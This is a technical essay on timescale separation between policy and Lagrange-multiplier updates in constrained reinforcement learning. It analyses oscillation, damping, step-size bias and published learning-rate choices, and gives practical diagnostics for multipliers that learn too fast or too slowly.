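Let the actor have one parameter, and let x = θ − θ* and μ = λ − λ* be the distances from the saddle point. Write h for minus the second derivative of L in θ, which is positive at a strict local maximum, and g for the derivative of J_C. If t counts updates and the steps are small, then

dx/dt = −η_θ(hx + gμ) and dμ/dt = η_λgx.

A solution proportional to e^{st} exists only if

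s² + η_θhs + η_θη_λg² = 0.

The same equation describes a mass on a spring, with friction η_θh and stiffness η_θη_λg². Its roots are

s = (η_θ/2)(−h ± √(h² − 4rg²)).

If h is positive, both roots have negative real parts, so the saddle point is stable at every ratio. The iterates approach it without oscillating if r ≤ h²/(4g²) and spiral inwards if r is larger. The spiral shrinks at rate η_θh/2, which does not depend on r.

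Far below the threshold, one root is much larger in magnitude than the other. The larger root is about −η_θh and determines how fast the actor approaches its best response. The smaller is about −η_λg²/h, where g²/h is the rate at which the cost of the best response falls as λ rises. Reducing η_λ tenfold therefore makes the final approach take about ten times as long.

These statements hold for small steps. When both updates use the old values of θ and λ, an oscillating pair must also satisfy η_λ < h/g² to converge, because each finite step slightly overshoots the continuous-time trajectory.

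### The two-action example at four ratios

With an entropy bonus of weight τ and p = 1/(1 + e^{−x}), the derivative of L with respect to x is p(1 − p)(1 − λ − τx). At the rest point found earlier, where p = 0.3 and λ = 1 + 0.847τ, the derivatives are g = 0.21 and h = 0.21τ, so the condition for no oscillation becomes r ≤ τ²/4. For τ = 0.1, r can be at most 1/400.

The table uses τ = 0.1 and η_θ = 0.01. The last column gives the number of updates the slowest component takes to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7).

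| r | Oscillation | Updates to shrink by e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Period of about 3,000 updates | 9,500 |
| 1/40 | Period of about 20,000 updates | 9,500 |
| 1/400 | None | 9,500 |
| 1/40,000 | None | 1,900,000 |

Too little separation does not slow the decay here, while a hundredfold excess makes the run 200 times longer. Excess separation also increases the net violation, which equals the change in λ divided by η_λ as long as λ stays away from its bounds. Raising λ from 0 to 1.085 therefore requires a net violation of about 43,000 at r = 1/400 and 4.3 million at r = 1/40,000. The latter is equivalent to always taking the risky action for about six million updates. At r = 1 the net violation is only 108, though slack in some parts of the cycle offsets violations in others.

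The threshold also depends on units and on the policy's parametrisation. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies h by ten and the threshold by 100. A natural-gradient actor divides the slope by p(1 − p), which makes the actor 4.8 times faster near p = 0.3 and raises the threshold from 1/400 to about 1/84. So a ratio that works on one task is weak evidence about the right ratio for another.

At τ = 0 there is no damping, so the iterates circle the saddle point at any fixed ratio, as they did with the natural-gradient actor. With finite simultaneous steps, they slowly spiral outward instead.

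### What a ratio tending to zero buys

A ratio that tends to zero eventually falls below h²/(4g²) for any positive h, so nobody needs to know the threshold in advance. This is useful because h and g are properties of a solution that the algorithm hasn't found yet. But the ratio can take very long to fall far enough. With the exponents 0.8 and 1 from the earlier table and equal constants, r = n^{−0.2}, which takes about 10¹³ updates to reach 1/400. If h is zero, the threshold is also zero, so no positive ratio falls below it.

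The condition h > 0 ensures local stability even without a vanishing ratio. The vanishing ratio is mainly useful far from the solution, where the linear equation no longer holds and the proof requires the actor to stay close to its best response as λ changes.

### Finite separation in gradient descent-ascent

The linear example that diverged at equal speeds needed a ratio below 1/2 to converge. The slow variable's own dynamics moved it away from the solution, and only a fast enough x could counteract this. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) studies this situation for two players who follow the gradients of one function, one minimising it and the other maximising it. In the paper's first example, the solution is stable only if the maximiser learns more than twice as fast as the minimiser.

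Fiez and Ratliff's main theorem concerns critical points where the maximiser's curvature and the curvature of the minimiser's reduced problem are both nondegenerate. Such a point is stable for every sufficiently large finite separation if and only if it is a strict local minmax point, meaning that the maximiser is at a strict local maximum and the value of this maximum curves upwards as the minimiser moves. They also show how to compute the smallest sufficient separation from the second derivatives at the point, by finding where an eigenvalue reaches the boundary of stability.

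For a Lagrangian, the actor is the maximiser and the multiplier is the minimiser. L is a straight line in λ, so the multiplier never pushes itself away, and the smallest sufficient separation is zero. With many parameters, let H be minus the matrix of second derivatives of L in θ, and let g be the gradient of J_C. Along the linearised equations,

d/dt(|x|²/η_θ + μ²/η_λ) = −2xᵀHx.

If H is positive definite and g is not zero, this total keeps falling until both distances vanish, whatever the ratio of the rates. The same holds for several constraints if their gradients are linearly independent.

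The "only if" half of the theorem matters more for constrained problems. In the earlier example with reward p², the constrained optimum was not a local maximum of L, and it was unstable at every ratio. With two parameters, such an optimum can be stable, but only when the multiplier is fast. Take

J_R = 3θ₁ − (θ₁² + 4θ₁θ₂ + θ₂²)/2 and J_C − α = 3θ₁.

The point θ = (0, 0) with λ = 1 is a strict local optimum within the limit, but L rises from it along the direction (1, −1). The characteristic equation, with time measured in units of 1/η_θ, is

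s³ + 2s² + (9r − 3)s + 9r = 0,

and all its roots have negative real parts only if r > 2/3. Equal rates therefore hold the actor at the optimum, while a slow multiplier lets it escape. Fiez and Ratliff prove a general version: if a critical point is stable at equal rates but is not a strict local minmax point, it becomes unstable beyond some finite separation. They regard this as an advantage, since such points lack meaning as equilibria of the game. In a constrained problem, however, they can include the solution one wants.

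### Adding friction with a penalty

Platt and Barr derived the oscillator in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, long before deep reinforcement learning. They wanted neural circuits to minimise a function f subject to g = 0, so they had the state descend the Lagrangian while the multiplier ascended it. Differentiating the state's equation once and substituting the multiplier's equation gives the equation of motion for a mass with friction and a restoring force. The friction is the matrix of second derivatives of f plus λ times that of g, which corresponds to H here. The energy is a kinetic term plus g²/2. If the friction matrix is positive definite and the state stays bounded, the energy decreases and the system comes to rest with g = 0.

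They also report that when one multiplies the constraint by a larger gain, the state begins to oscillate, the frequency rises and convergence takes longer. The one-parameter equation reproduces the first two effects, but above the threshold its decay rate stays at η_θh/2 for any gain. The slower convergence must therefore come from something the equation leaves out, such as other parameters or nonlinearity.

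One of their test problems, recovering a permutation matrix from a noisy signal, resembles the two-action example without entropy. The objective was linear, and the basic method oscillated without damping. Adding a penalty (c/2)g² to the function being minimised damped the oscillations for any c from 0.02 to 2, and c = 0.2 was adequate for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 matrices. Near the constraint, the penalty adds c times the outer product of the constraint gradient with itself to the friction matrix, so it acts only in the direction that changes g. The augmented Lagrangian of Lu and colleagues works the same way.

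### PID control of the multiplier

The ordinary multiplier is an accumulated sum of past violations. Control engineers call this integral control and usually combine it with a term for the present error and another for its rate of change, which gives proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied the full rule to constrained reinforcement learning:

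λ = max(0, I + K_P(J_C − α) + K_D · recent increase in J_C).

Here I is the usual accumulated multiplier, and K_P and K_D are the strengths of the new terms. Near a saddle point, with time measured on the actor's clock and K_D scaled to match, the characteristic equation becomes

(1 + K_Dg²)s² + (h + K_Pg²)s + rg² = 0.

The proportional term damps the dynamics exactly as a penalty does, but it acts through the multiplier, so the Lagrangian stays unchanged. It doesn't move the solution, because the constraint violation is zero there. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, setting K_P = 1 raises the threshold for the rate ratio from 1/400 to about 1/42. Without entropy, the same K_P raises it from zero to about 1/91, so the policy can converge to p = 0.3. In the example with reward p², a K_P above 2 makes the unstable optimum stable.

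The derivative term adds inertia. It slows the actor in the direction that changes the cost, which weakens both the friction and the restoring force relative to the mass. In the linear equation it lowers the threshold for oscillation, to

r ≤ (h + K_Pg²)²/(4g²(1 + K_Dg²)).

Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability. Their implementation avoids part of the problem by reacting only when the cost increases, so it resists increases without slowing decreases. The linear equation doesn't describe this version because it assumes the same response in both cases.

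They tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym. In a task where a four-legged robot must reach a goal with a cost limit of 50, they varied the multiplier's learning rate over several orders of magnitude. With the ordinary method, higher rates made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but returns fell. The oscillator explains both the shorter period and the smaller swings, since with little friction an error of size μ in λ produces swings of about μ/√r in θ. It does not explain why the oscillations disappeared, which suggests that the multiplier had become too fast for a small-step description. At the highest rates, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the actor alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost.

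With a proportional gain K_P of 0.25 or 1, most oscillations fell to the noise level at learning rates above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high at rates up to 0.1. Proportional control reduced the total violation during training on four tasks, over a wide range of learning rates. When the four-legged robot had to press buttons, derivative control removed the initial overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

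Some of this performance may depend on other changes that Stooke and colleagues made. They used separate value estimates for reward and cost because λ can change quickly. They also divided the policy gradient by 1 + λ, in both their method and the baselines, to keep its size steady. For a plain gradient step, this division makes the effective ratio (1 + λ)r, so the actor slows down relative to the multiplier when λ is large.

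In an independent comparison, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier on TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO), even after substantial tuning. On a task in which a simulated car must reach a goal, the mean cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID control, at 83 against 64. These figures don't measure the size of the oscillations, so they don't contradict the damping result. They suggest, however, that better damping may help little where oscillation is not the main cause of violations.

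### Constant steps under noise

With noisy measurements and constant steps, the iterates settle into a stationary distribution, in which friction removes variation as fast as noise adds it. Suppose the actor's gradient samples have variance σ² and the cost samples have variance ς², with independent errors. For small steps the linearised equations then give

Var θ = (η_θσ² + η_λς²)/(2h),

Var λ = r Var θ + η_λhς²/(2g²).

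A smaller η_λ makes the multiplier steadier but barely steadies the actor once η_λς² is much smaller than η_θσ². With τ = 0.1, η_θ = 0.01, r = 1/400 and σ² = 1, the standard deviation of x is about 0.49, so the policy typically moves between p = 0.2 and p = 0.4. As h tends to zero, the variance grows without bound because nothing damps the fluctuations.

As with the switching policies, the average cost still equals α if the cost measurements are unbiased and λ stays away from its bounds, but the mean parameters generally differ from θ* and λ*. In the example, p is a curved function of x, so keeping the average p at 0.3 requires the average x to be about 0.05 too low. Deploying the averaged parameter therefore gives p = 0.29 instead of 0.3.

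Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, worked out the stationary distribution for linear updates driven by a Markov chain. They require both a small fast step and a small ratio, but the ratio can stay constant. The iterates converge to a unique stationary distribution at an exponential rate set by the slow step. The variance of each iterate is at most proportional to its own step size, as in the formulas above, but the bias of each depends on both:

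bias ≈ η_λb₁ + η_θb₂.

A slowly updated multiplier can have little noise and still settle around the wrong value, because the bias from the actor's larger steps also affects it. A linear update with independent samples would not have this bias, which arises here because the noise is correlated over time and depends on the iterates. In simulations with two variables on each timescale and a ten-state Markov chain, Kwon and colleagues found that the slow iterate's bias depended on both step sizes, while its variance depended mostly on its own step size.

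Nonlinear updates add bias from curvature, as in the two-action example. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, give the leading terms as

η_θb₀ + η_λb₁ + (η_λ²/η_θ)b₂ = η_θ(b₀ + rb₁ + r²b₂).

The error in this expansion stays controlled as r tends to zero. In that limit the bias approaches η_θb₀, so removing it requires a smaller actor step rather than a slower multiplier.

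*The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026) bounds both the bias and the mean squared error by a multiple of η_θ + r². Once r is below √η_θ (0.01 when η_θ = 0.0001), reducing it further does not improve the order of the bound. The paper also gives a nonlinear example in which the slow iterate's squared error stays of order η_θ however small its own step is. In the linear case, the corresponding bound is of order η_λ + η_θ², which is much smaller when the multiplier is slow.

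The r² term may be an artefact of the proof. Lamouri and colleagues found an example where the fast iterate's error has this size, but the example's slow drift violates one of their assumptions. In Madhusudanarao and Singh's expansion, r² appears only multiplied by η_θ, but they assume smoother updates and assume in advance that the stationary error shrinks with η_θ.

Averaging the iterates over the later part of a run reduces the variance but not the bias. Extrapolation can remove the leading term of the bias by combining the averages from two runs, one with both step sizes doubled so that their ratio stays the same. Doubling the average from the run with smaller steps and subtracting the other average cancels every bias term proportional to the step sizes. Kwon and colleagues show that, in the linear case, this reduces the squared bias from order η_θ² to order η_θ⁴.

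The weights used to combine the runs must change if the step-size ratio differs between them. With η_λ = η_θ^{1.2}, the three bias terms have exponents 1, 1.2 and 1.4 in η_θ. If the finer run halves η_θ, the usual combination cancels the first term but leaves about 13% of the coarser run's second term and 24% of its third, both with the opposite sign. Madhusudanarao and Singh derive weights that match these exponents.

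Applying these results to a constrained actor-critic requires further assumptions. Kwon and colleagues assume, as do Madhusudanarao and Singh, that the updates do not influence the Markov chain, which rules out an actor. Lamouri and colleagues allow this influence, but require bounded iterates and an actor whose drift pulls it steadily towards a single best response from anywhere in the permitted parameter set. Even the two-action example meets the drift condition only if the set is small enough to exclude the plateaus near p = 0 and p = 1.

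## Step sizes in deep reinforcement learning against the conditions of the proofs

RCPO's experiments used almost constant learning rates, so the fixed-ratio analysis describes them better than the convergence theorem does. For the six robots, Tessler and colleagues set the actor's rate to 0.0003, the critic's to 0.00015 and the multiplier's to 0.0000005. For the rover, they used 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.000025. The critic's rate is half the actor's in both cases, although the proof and the printed algorithm require the critic's to be the largest. The multiplier's rate is the smallest, as required, at 1/600 of the actor's for the robots and 1/40 for the rover.

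Tessler and colleagues report only one decaying rate, the multiplier's in the robot experiments. They multiply it by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each step "in order to avoid oscillations". Halving the rate would take about 690 million steps, and each run lasted only a million samples, enough to reduce it by 0.1%, so the decay probably had little effect on any oscillation. If continued forever, it would make the ratio η_λ/η_θ tend to zero, as the theorem requires. But the multiplier's step sizes would then add up to only 500, whereas the Robbins–Monro conditions require an infinite sum. Those conditions also require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum, which the constant rates of the actor and critic violate.

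For the rover, Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 to shorten the initial phase. With one update per episode and a crash limit of 0.01, λ would take at least 24,000 episodes to rise from zero to 0.6, even if every episode ended in a crash.

### Rates in later work

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) train a reachability function alongside the critics, policy and multiplier. This function estimates the probability that even the safest policy will enter an unsafe state. The theorem requires the function's step size to lie between those of the policy and the multiplier. The initial learning rates follow this order, with 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for the reachability function and 0.00005 for the multiplier. All four fall to zero during the run. The paper specifies a linear decay for the critics,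 policy and multiplier, so the ratios between those three rates stay constant.

In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) train a robot arm with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that reuses stored data and adds an entropy bonus. They also learn a certificate, a function that should decrease whenever the arm moves safely. Their theorem requires the policy to learn fastest, the certificate more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Their learning rates are in the reverse order: 0.0003 for the policy, 0.003 for the certificate and 0.02 for the multiplier.

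| Setting | Critic | Actor | Multiplier | Actor rate ÷ multiplier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, robots | 0.00015 | 0.0003 | 0.0000005 | 600 |
| Tessler and colleagues, rover | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.000025 | 40 |
| Ganai and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 6 |
| Cirrincione and Fagiolini | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

The last column varies by a factor of 40,000. Much of this variation may be only apparent, because how fast a parameter changes depends on more than its learning rate.

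### From learning rates to movement per sample

How far a parameter moves depends on its learning rate, the size of the gradient, the optimiser and the number of updates per sample. For example, in RCPO's HalfCheetah experiment, the robot used 37.8% torque without a penalty, which exceeds the 25% limit by 0.128 as a fraction. The printed algorithm updates the multiplier λ once per episode, and a HalfCheetah episode normally lasts 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, λ therefore rises by 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.128 = 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ per episode, or 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per sample.

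The actor updates far more often than the multiplier. With common PPO settings, it makes ten passes over each batch of 2,048 samples in groups of 64, which gives 320 gradient steps per batch. With the Adam optimiser, each step typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate. An actor parameter can therefore move by up to 0.00005 per sample, which is roughly 700,000 times the multiplier's speed instead of 600 times.

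At this speed, λ would be only about 0.00006 after a million samples. The penalty would then be about 0.00002 per step, against a reward of about 3. A penalty that small could hardly have reduced the torque to the reported 26.7%. The implementation probably moved λ faster than the printed algorithm would, by updating it more often or by measuring torque on a different scale. We therefore can't work out how separated the timescales were in this run from the published learning rates alone.

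Some methods slow the multiplier by updating it less often. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), the safety critic has a learning rate of 0.0003 and the multiplier has a learning rate of 0.00001, a ratio of 30. The settings for one of the methods, Feasible Actor-Critic, also include a multiplier delay of 12. If this means one multiplier update for every 12 critic updates, the ratio per critic update becomes 360.

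Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, compared penalty weights that change once per episode with weights that change at every step, in cellular networks with limits on base-station energy use and on how often users switch stations. The stepwise weights came from virtual queues, which are running totals of use above the budget. At the default settings, a queue-based policy came close to its final performance after one training episode, while adapting multipliers across episodes took more training. But the queue weights took time to build up, which delayed enforcement when budgets were tight. Rescaling the weights removed much of this disadvantage. The comparison does not isolate the effect of update frequency, because the two kinds of method also give the policy different information about the remaining budget.

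### Adam changes the ratio during the run

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient is steady, the parameter moves by about the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. If the squared gradient has a steady average, Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a step size of η divided by the root-mean-square gradient. The effective ratio of the multiplier's step to the actor's is then

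(η_λ/η_θ) × (typical actor gradient)/(typical violation).

Ganai and colleagues set the multiplier's nominal rate to 1/6 of the actor's. If a typical component of the actor's gradient is 0.001 and the cost exceeds its limit by 10, the effective ratio is 1/60,000. If the violation falls to 0.1 and the actor's gradient stays the same size, the ratio rises to 1/600. The multiplier therefore speeds up relative to the actor as the cost approaches its limit, whereas the theorem requires it to slow down.

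Adam also weakens the earlier guarantee on the average violation, which relied on λ adding up past violations. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit by 10 for a long period and then stays 0.1 below it for an equally long one. If both periods are much longer than Adam's memory, typically about 1,000 updates, λ rises and then falls by about the same amount, even though the average violation is almost 5.

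*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (Heusel et al., 2017) extended two-timescale theory to Adam for image-generating networks. It showed that Adam follows the equation of a heavy ball with friction if the average squared gradient is stationary and Adam averages past gradients over a window that lengthens as its steps shrink. In deep reinforcement learning, the window usually has a fixed length and the gradients change with the policy and λ, so the result does not apply directly.

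Ganai and colleagues also compute the multiplier λ from a parameter ω as λ = ln(1 + e^ω), which keeps λ positive. The slope of this function is 1 − e^{−λ}, so at λ = 0.01, λ changes about a hundredth as fast as ω. With a learning rate that starts at 0.00005 and decays linearly, ω needs about 40,000 Adam updates in one direction to move by 1. A multiplier that starts near zero can therefore stay small for much of a run, however large the violation.

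### Neural critics and shared layers

The convergence argument for the critic relied on linear features. Ganai and colleagues instead assume that wide enough networks let the critics reach a global minimum. A wide enough network can represent the true value function, but temporal-difference learning may not find it, because the target contains the network's own estimate and moves with it. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, so the linear proof might carry over to them. A proof would still have to establish this near-linear behavior for the networks used here, which have two hidden layers of 256 units, and show that it persists as the policy changes.

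Also, the critic in RCPO's rover network cannot converge while the actor stays fixed, because the two share three convolutional layers with about 9,200 weights. Each then has its own fully connected layers.

A partial remedy is to let the shared layers learn at the actor's speed and treat only the critic's own layers as fast. If the critic's only layer of its own were a linear output layer, it would be a linear critic with slowly changing features, and the earlier argument would apply as long as the features stayed linearly independent. The rover's critic also has a hidden layer of its own, so it remains nonlinear even with the shared weights fixed.

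### Replay data and target networks

Many off-policy methods, including SAC, train on a replay buffer of past transitions. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual Lagrangian version, which trains a reward critic and a cost critic, then updates the policy and the multiplier in turn. Training the critics first in each round does not separate the timescales. If the critics, policy and multiplier each take one step of similar size per round, they move at similar speeds whatever their order.

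The proofs assume that each transition comes from the current policy, but if a buffer holds the last million transitions, their average age is half a million steps. The multiplier causes little trouble, because the buffer can store rewards and costs separately and the algorithm can combine them with the current λ. But the actions and the visit frequencies still come from older policies. Even a linear critic can diverge when its data come from a different policy, as the earlier example with one feature and two states showed.

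The cost critic matters more if updates to the multiplier λ use its estimates rather than measured costs, as in RCPO. If the critic underestimates the cost by b, λ settles where the true cost is α + b. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists value-estimation bias as a weakness of the Lagrangian version of SAC.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), this bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and established methods for reducing it did not help. Updating λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode fixed the problem and was stable when the multiplier's learning rate was low enough. The critic still affected the policy's gradient but no longer determined the value at which λ settled.

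Target networks add another timescale. A target network is a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the estimate of the next state's value. Each update moves the copy a fraction τ of the way toward the current critic. Even if the critic fits its targets perfectly, each update multiplies a value error that is the same in every state by 1 − τ(1 − γ). Cirrincione and Fagiolini use τ = 0.005 and γ = 0.98, so such an error takes about 10,000 updates to shrink by a factor of e. Their main training run had 75 episodes of 250 steps, so with one update per step, about 15% of the initial error would remain at the end. A uniform error does not bias the actor, but in a cost critic used to update the multiplier λ, it would shift the cost at which λ settles.

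The theorem could cover a target network by treating it as another learner with its own step size, τ. Then τ would have to shrink over time, and the actor's step size would have to shrink faster. If τ is constant, only the constant-step results could apply, and they rely on conditions that neural networks rarely meet.

### Clipped policy updates

PPO reuses each batch of data for several passes. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount from 1 in the direction the sample favours, the sample no longer contributes to the gradient. Ganai and colleagues set this amount to 0.2 and use a target divergence of 0.1 between the old and new policies.

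In PPO, if many samples have reached the clipping threshold, raising the actor's learning rate tenfold makes the policy change much less than ten times as fast. The average update also differs from the gradient of L, because later passes use data collected before the policy changed and omit the clipped samples. Slowing the multiplier updates tenfold therefore has a different effect from raising the actor's learning rate tenfold, although both give the same nominal ratio of step sizes.

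*Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner et al., 2020) applies two-timescale theory to PPO. The result allows deep networks for both actor and critic, data from complete episodes, and policies that become greedier during training. It requires assumptions about the stability of each learner and does not include a multiplier. A constrained version would also have to show that the limit of PPO changes smoothly with λ, and the two-action example shows that it does not without an entropy bonus.

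### How the theorem enters papers on deep networks

Borkar's theorem requires each faster network to have a stable, Lipschitz equilibrium, and one must prove this separately from the step-size conditions. Papers often cite the theorem as though the order of the learning rates were its main assumption. For example, the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says earlier work showed that a method with three neural networks can reach its goal "primarily by configuring the learning rate schedules", then lists the Robbins–Monro conditions and the two ratio conditions.

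The theorem that Ganai and colleagues apply requires one equilibrium to attract solutions from everywhere. Their assumption about wide networks provides this for the critics. For the policy, they show only that a local optimum attracts solutions that start close enough to it. If the policy has several local optima, each can attract nearby solutions, but none can attract solutions from everywhere, as the theorem requires.

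To show that the reachability function's update is a contraction, the proof applies the same policy to two different reachability functions. But the policy learns faster than the reachability function and adapts to it, so on this timescale two different functions lead to two different policies. The update may then no longer be a contraction, for the same reason that a critic slower than its actor no longer has a linear equation.

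Unlike RCPO's multiplier, the λ used by Ganai and colleagues can rise but never fall, apart from the effect of critic errors, because they require zero cost wherever possible and costs are never negative. λ stops rising only when the costs vanish in the states that the reachability function classes as possibly safe, when it reaches its cap, or when its learning rate reaches zero. If small costs remain, the learning rate's decay schedule determines the final λ, so the run may end before λ reaches a solution of the optimisation problem.

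Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge a gap between their theorem and their implementation. They list five differences:

- replay data;
- target networks;
- an adaptive entropy coefficient, which acts as a fourth timescale;
- normalisation and gradient clipping in place of projection;
- a safeguard that restores an earlier version when training diverges.

The list omits the use of Adam and the reversed order of the learning rates. The reversal is hard to interpret because the multiplier uses the plain update while the networks use Adam. When the violation is close to its limit, the multiplier changes slowly despite its rate of 0.02. But the violation briefly reached 832 at episode 50, and a single update at that level would add about 17 to a multiplier that normally settled between 0.1 and 0.5.

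The policy settled first, then the certificate, then the multiplier. The training schedule is a simpler explanation for this order than the theorem's timescale separation, which is the explanation they give. The schedule held the multiplier at zero for the first 15 episodes and then tightened the safety condition until episode 55, so the multiplier could not have settled early at any learning rate. The evidence comes from one run, which a numerical error stopped after 75 episodes. The best policy came from episode 49, before the multiplier had settled.

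The multiplier also may not have influenced the policy at all, because the printed code passes the penalty to SAC as a single number with its gradient removed. Adding this number to SAC's loss would leave the policy's gradient unchanged, and subtracting it from every reward in the batch would penalise all actions equally. Unless the rest of the code handles the penalty differently, the policy and multiplier are not coupled in the way the theorem assumes.

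### Experiments that vary the multiplier

The OmniSafe library adds Lagrangian updates to up to six kinds of on-policy and off-policy algorithm, according to its *Lagrangian Methods*. These algorithms differ so much that the same learning rate for the multiplier λ may not suit them all. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* varied this rate for an off-policy Lagrangian method, on a task where a car must respect a speed limit, and for Feasible Actor-Critic on a driving simulator. Both methods were sensitive to the rate, and oscillations in λ visibly disturbed the learning curves. The paper's own method uses a fixed penalty factor instead, and its learning curves were almost identical for all large enough factors.

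Lowering the multiplier's rate increases the timescale separation, but it also limits how far λ can move before training ends. Poor results at a low rate may therefore only mean that λ never got high enough. The earlier sweep by Stooke and colleagues has the same limitation. To test separation alone, one could keep the multiplier's rate and number of updates fixed and vary the number of actor and critic updates between multiplier updates.

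The closest test of the order of the rates is an ablation by Ganai and colleagues, who changed only the reachability function's rate. Multiplying it by ten made it equal to the critics' rate and higher than the policy's. Dividing it by ten put it below the multiplier's. Both changes broke the required order and cut the reward by about half, while violations generally stayed the same. A hundredfold change in either direction reduced the reward almost to zero.

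Ganai and colleagues explain that a reachability function updated quickly describes the current policy instead of the safest one, while one updated slowly lets λ become very large before it adjusts. The second explanation is plausible because their multiplier can only rise. The ablation supports a separate, intermediate rate for the reachability function in their method, but tenfold changes to a well-chosen learning rate often hurt performance for other reasons. A sharper test would also include smaller changes on both sides of the point where the order reverses. None of the settings made the ratios tend to zero, so the experiment does not test the theorem's condition.

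*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares learned multipliers with fixed ones, using a version of PPO with temperature limits. The learned multipliers increased during training, so the controller at first followed power demand closely and violated the limits. Fixed multipliers of 0.4 and 0.5 were close to the learned values but led to larger and more frequent violations than the learned multipliers did.

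If the actor were always at its best response, equal final multipliers would give equally good policies. The result therefore suggests that the multiplier's path during training also matters. An actor that learns the task before the penalty gradually rises may reach a better local optimum than one trained with the full penalty from the start. Alternatively, the best response may jump near this multiplier, in which case a small difference between the fixed and learned values could change the cost a lot.

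*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) examines how these methods depend on the value of λ and on its automatic updates. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much suitable values differ between tasks. It tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and found the largest value up to which the return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty. This value was 1 for DarkRoom, a small navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and the HalfCheetah robot, and 30 for two other tasks.

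If the multipliers that tasks need differ by a similar factor, the plain update takes up to 30 times as long on one task as on another with the same violation and learning rate. In the same paper, the adaptive multiplier peaked on average at between a quarter and a half of the largest tolerable value, within three episodes on most tasks and in about ten on DarkRoom. These models adapt from the history of recent episodes, so their speed does not show how fast a policy trained by gradient steps would respond.

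Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the multiplier's update rule in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They attribute oscillations in ordinary and PID-controlled multipliers to sensitive parameters and phase lag. In the ordinary update, λ rises as long as the cost is above its limit, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to that limit. In a regular oscillation, this puts λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Their method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unknown disturbances and compensates for them. They report up to 74% fewer violations, violations up to 89% smaller, and average costs up to 67% lower.

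These are the largest improvements, not typical ones. They show that a different controller can help, but not how slow an ordinary multiplier needs to be. The RCPO reproduction showed that good results do not require the prescribed order of nominal rates. The later experiments show that performance can depend strongly on the multiplier's speed, but none compares a ratio that tends to zero with a constant ratio with all else equal.

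### Telling a fast multiplier from a slow one

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that a high learning rate for the multiplier λ causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence. Plotting λ, the measured cost and the return against the number of samples shows which problem a run has. Each random seed needs its own curves, because averaging runs that oscillate out of step can hide the oscillation.

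If the multiplier is too slow, the cost stays on one side of the limit for most of the run and λ keeps moving in the same direction. With the plain update and a steady violation, λ rises almost linearly. Doubling its learning rate should make the cost cross the limit sooner. A slow multiplier can also make the policy too cautious late in training. If λ has risen too far, the cost stays well below the limit while λ slowly falls. The cost curve may then look flat and feasible, but the run has not converged while λ is still falling.

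If the multiplier λ changes too fast, the cost repeatedly crosses the limit. λ peaks each time the cost falls back through the limit, and the return usually drops when λ is high. In severe cases, λ jumps between zero and its cap. A lower learning rate for λ or a proportional term in its update should reduce these oscillations.

Repeated crossings can also come from a policy that jumps between two best responses, and slowing the multiplier does not stop the jumps. Dividing the multiplier's learning rate η_λ by four in the plain update helps to distinguish this cause from a lightly damped linear oscillation. The oscillation's period is proportional to 1/√(η_θη_λ), so it should roughly double. If the policy switches only after λ crosses a wide range, the period should grow about fourfold.

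If λ is steady but the cost is not at the limit, neither diagnosis fits. When λ is strictly between zero and its cap, a likely cause is a biased cost estimate in the multiplier's update. Comparing this estimate with the average cost of complete episodes from the current policy will show whether it is biased.
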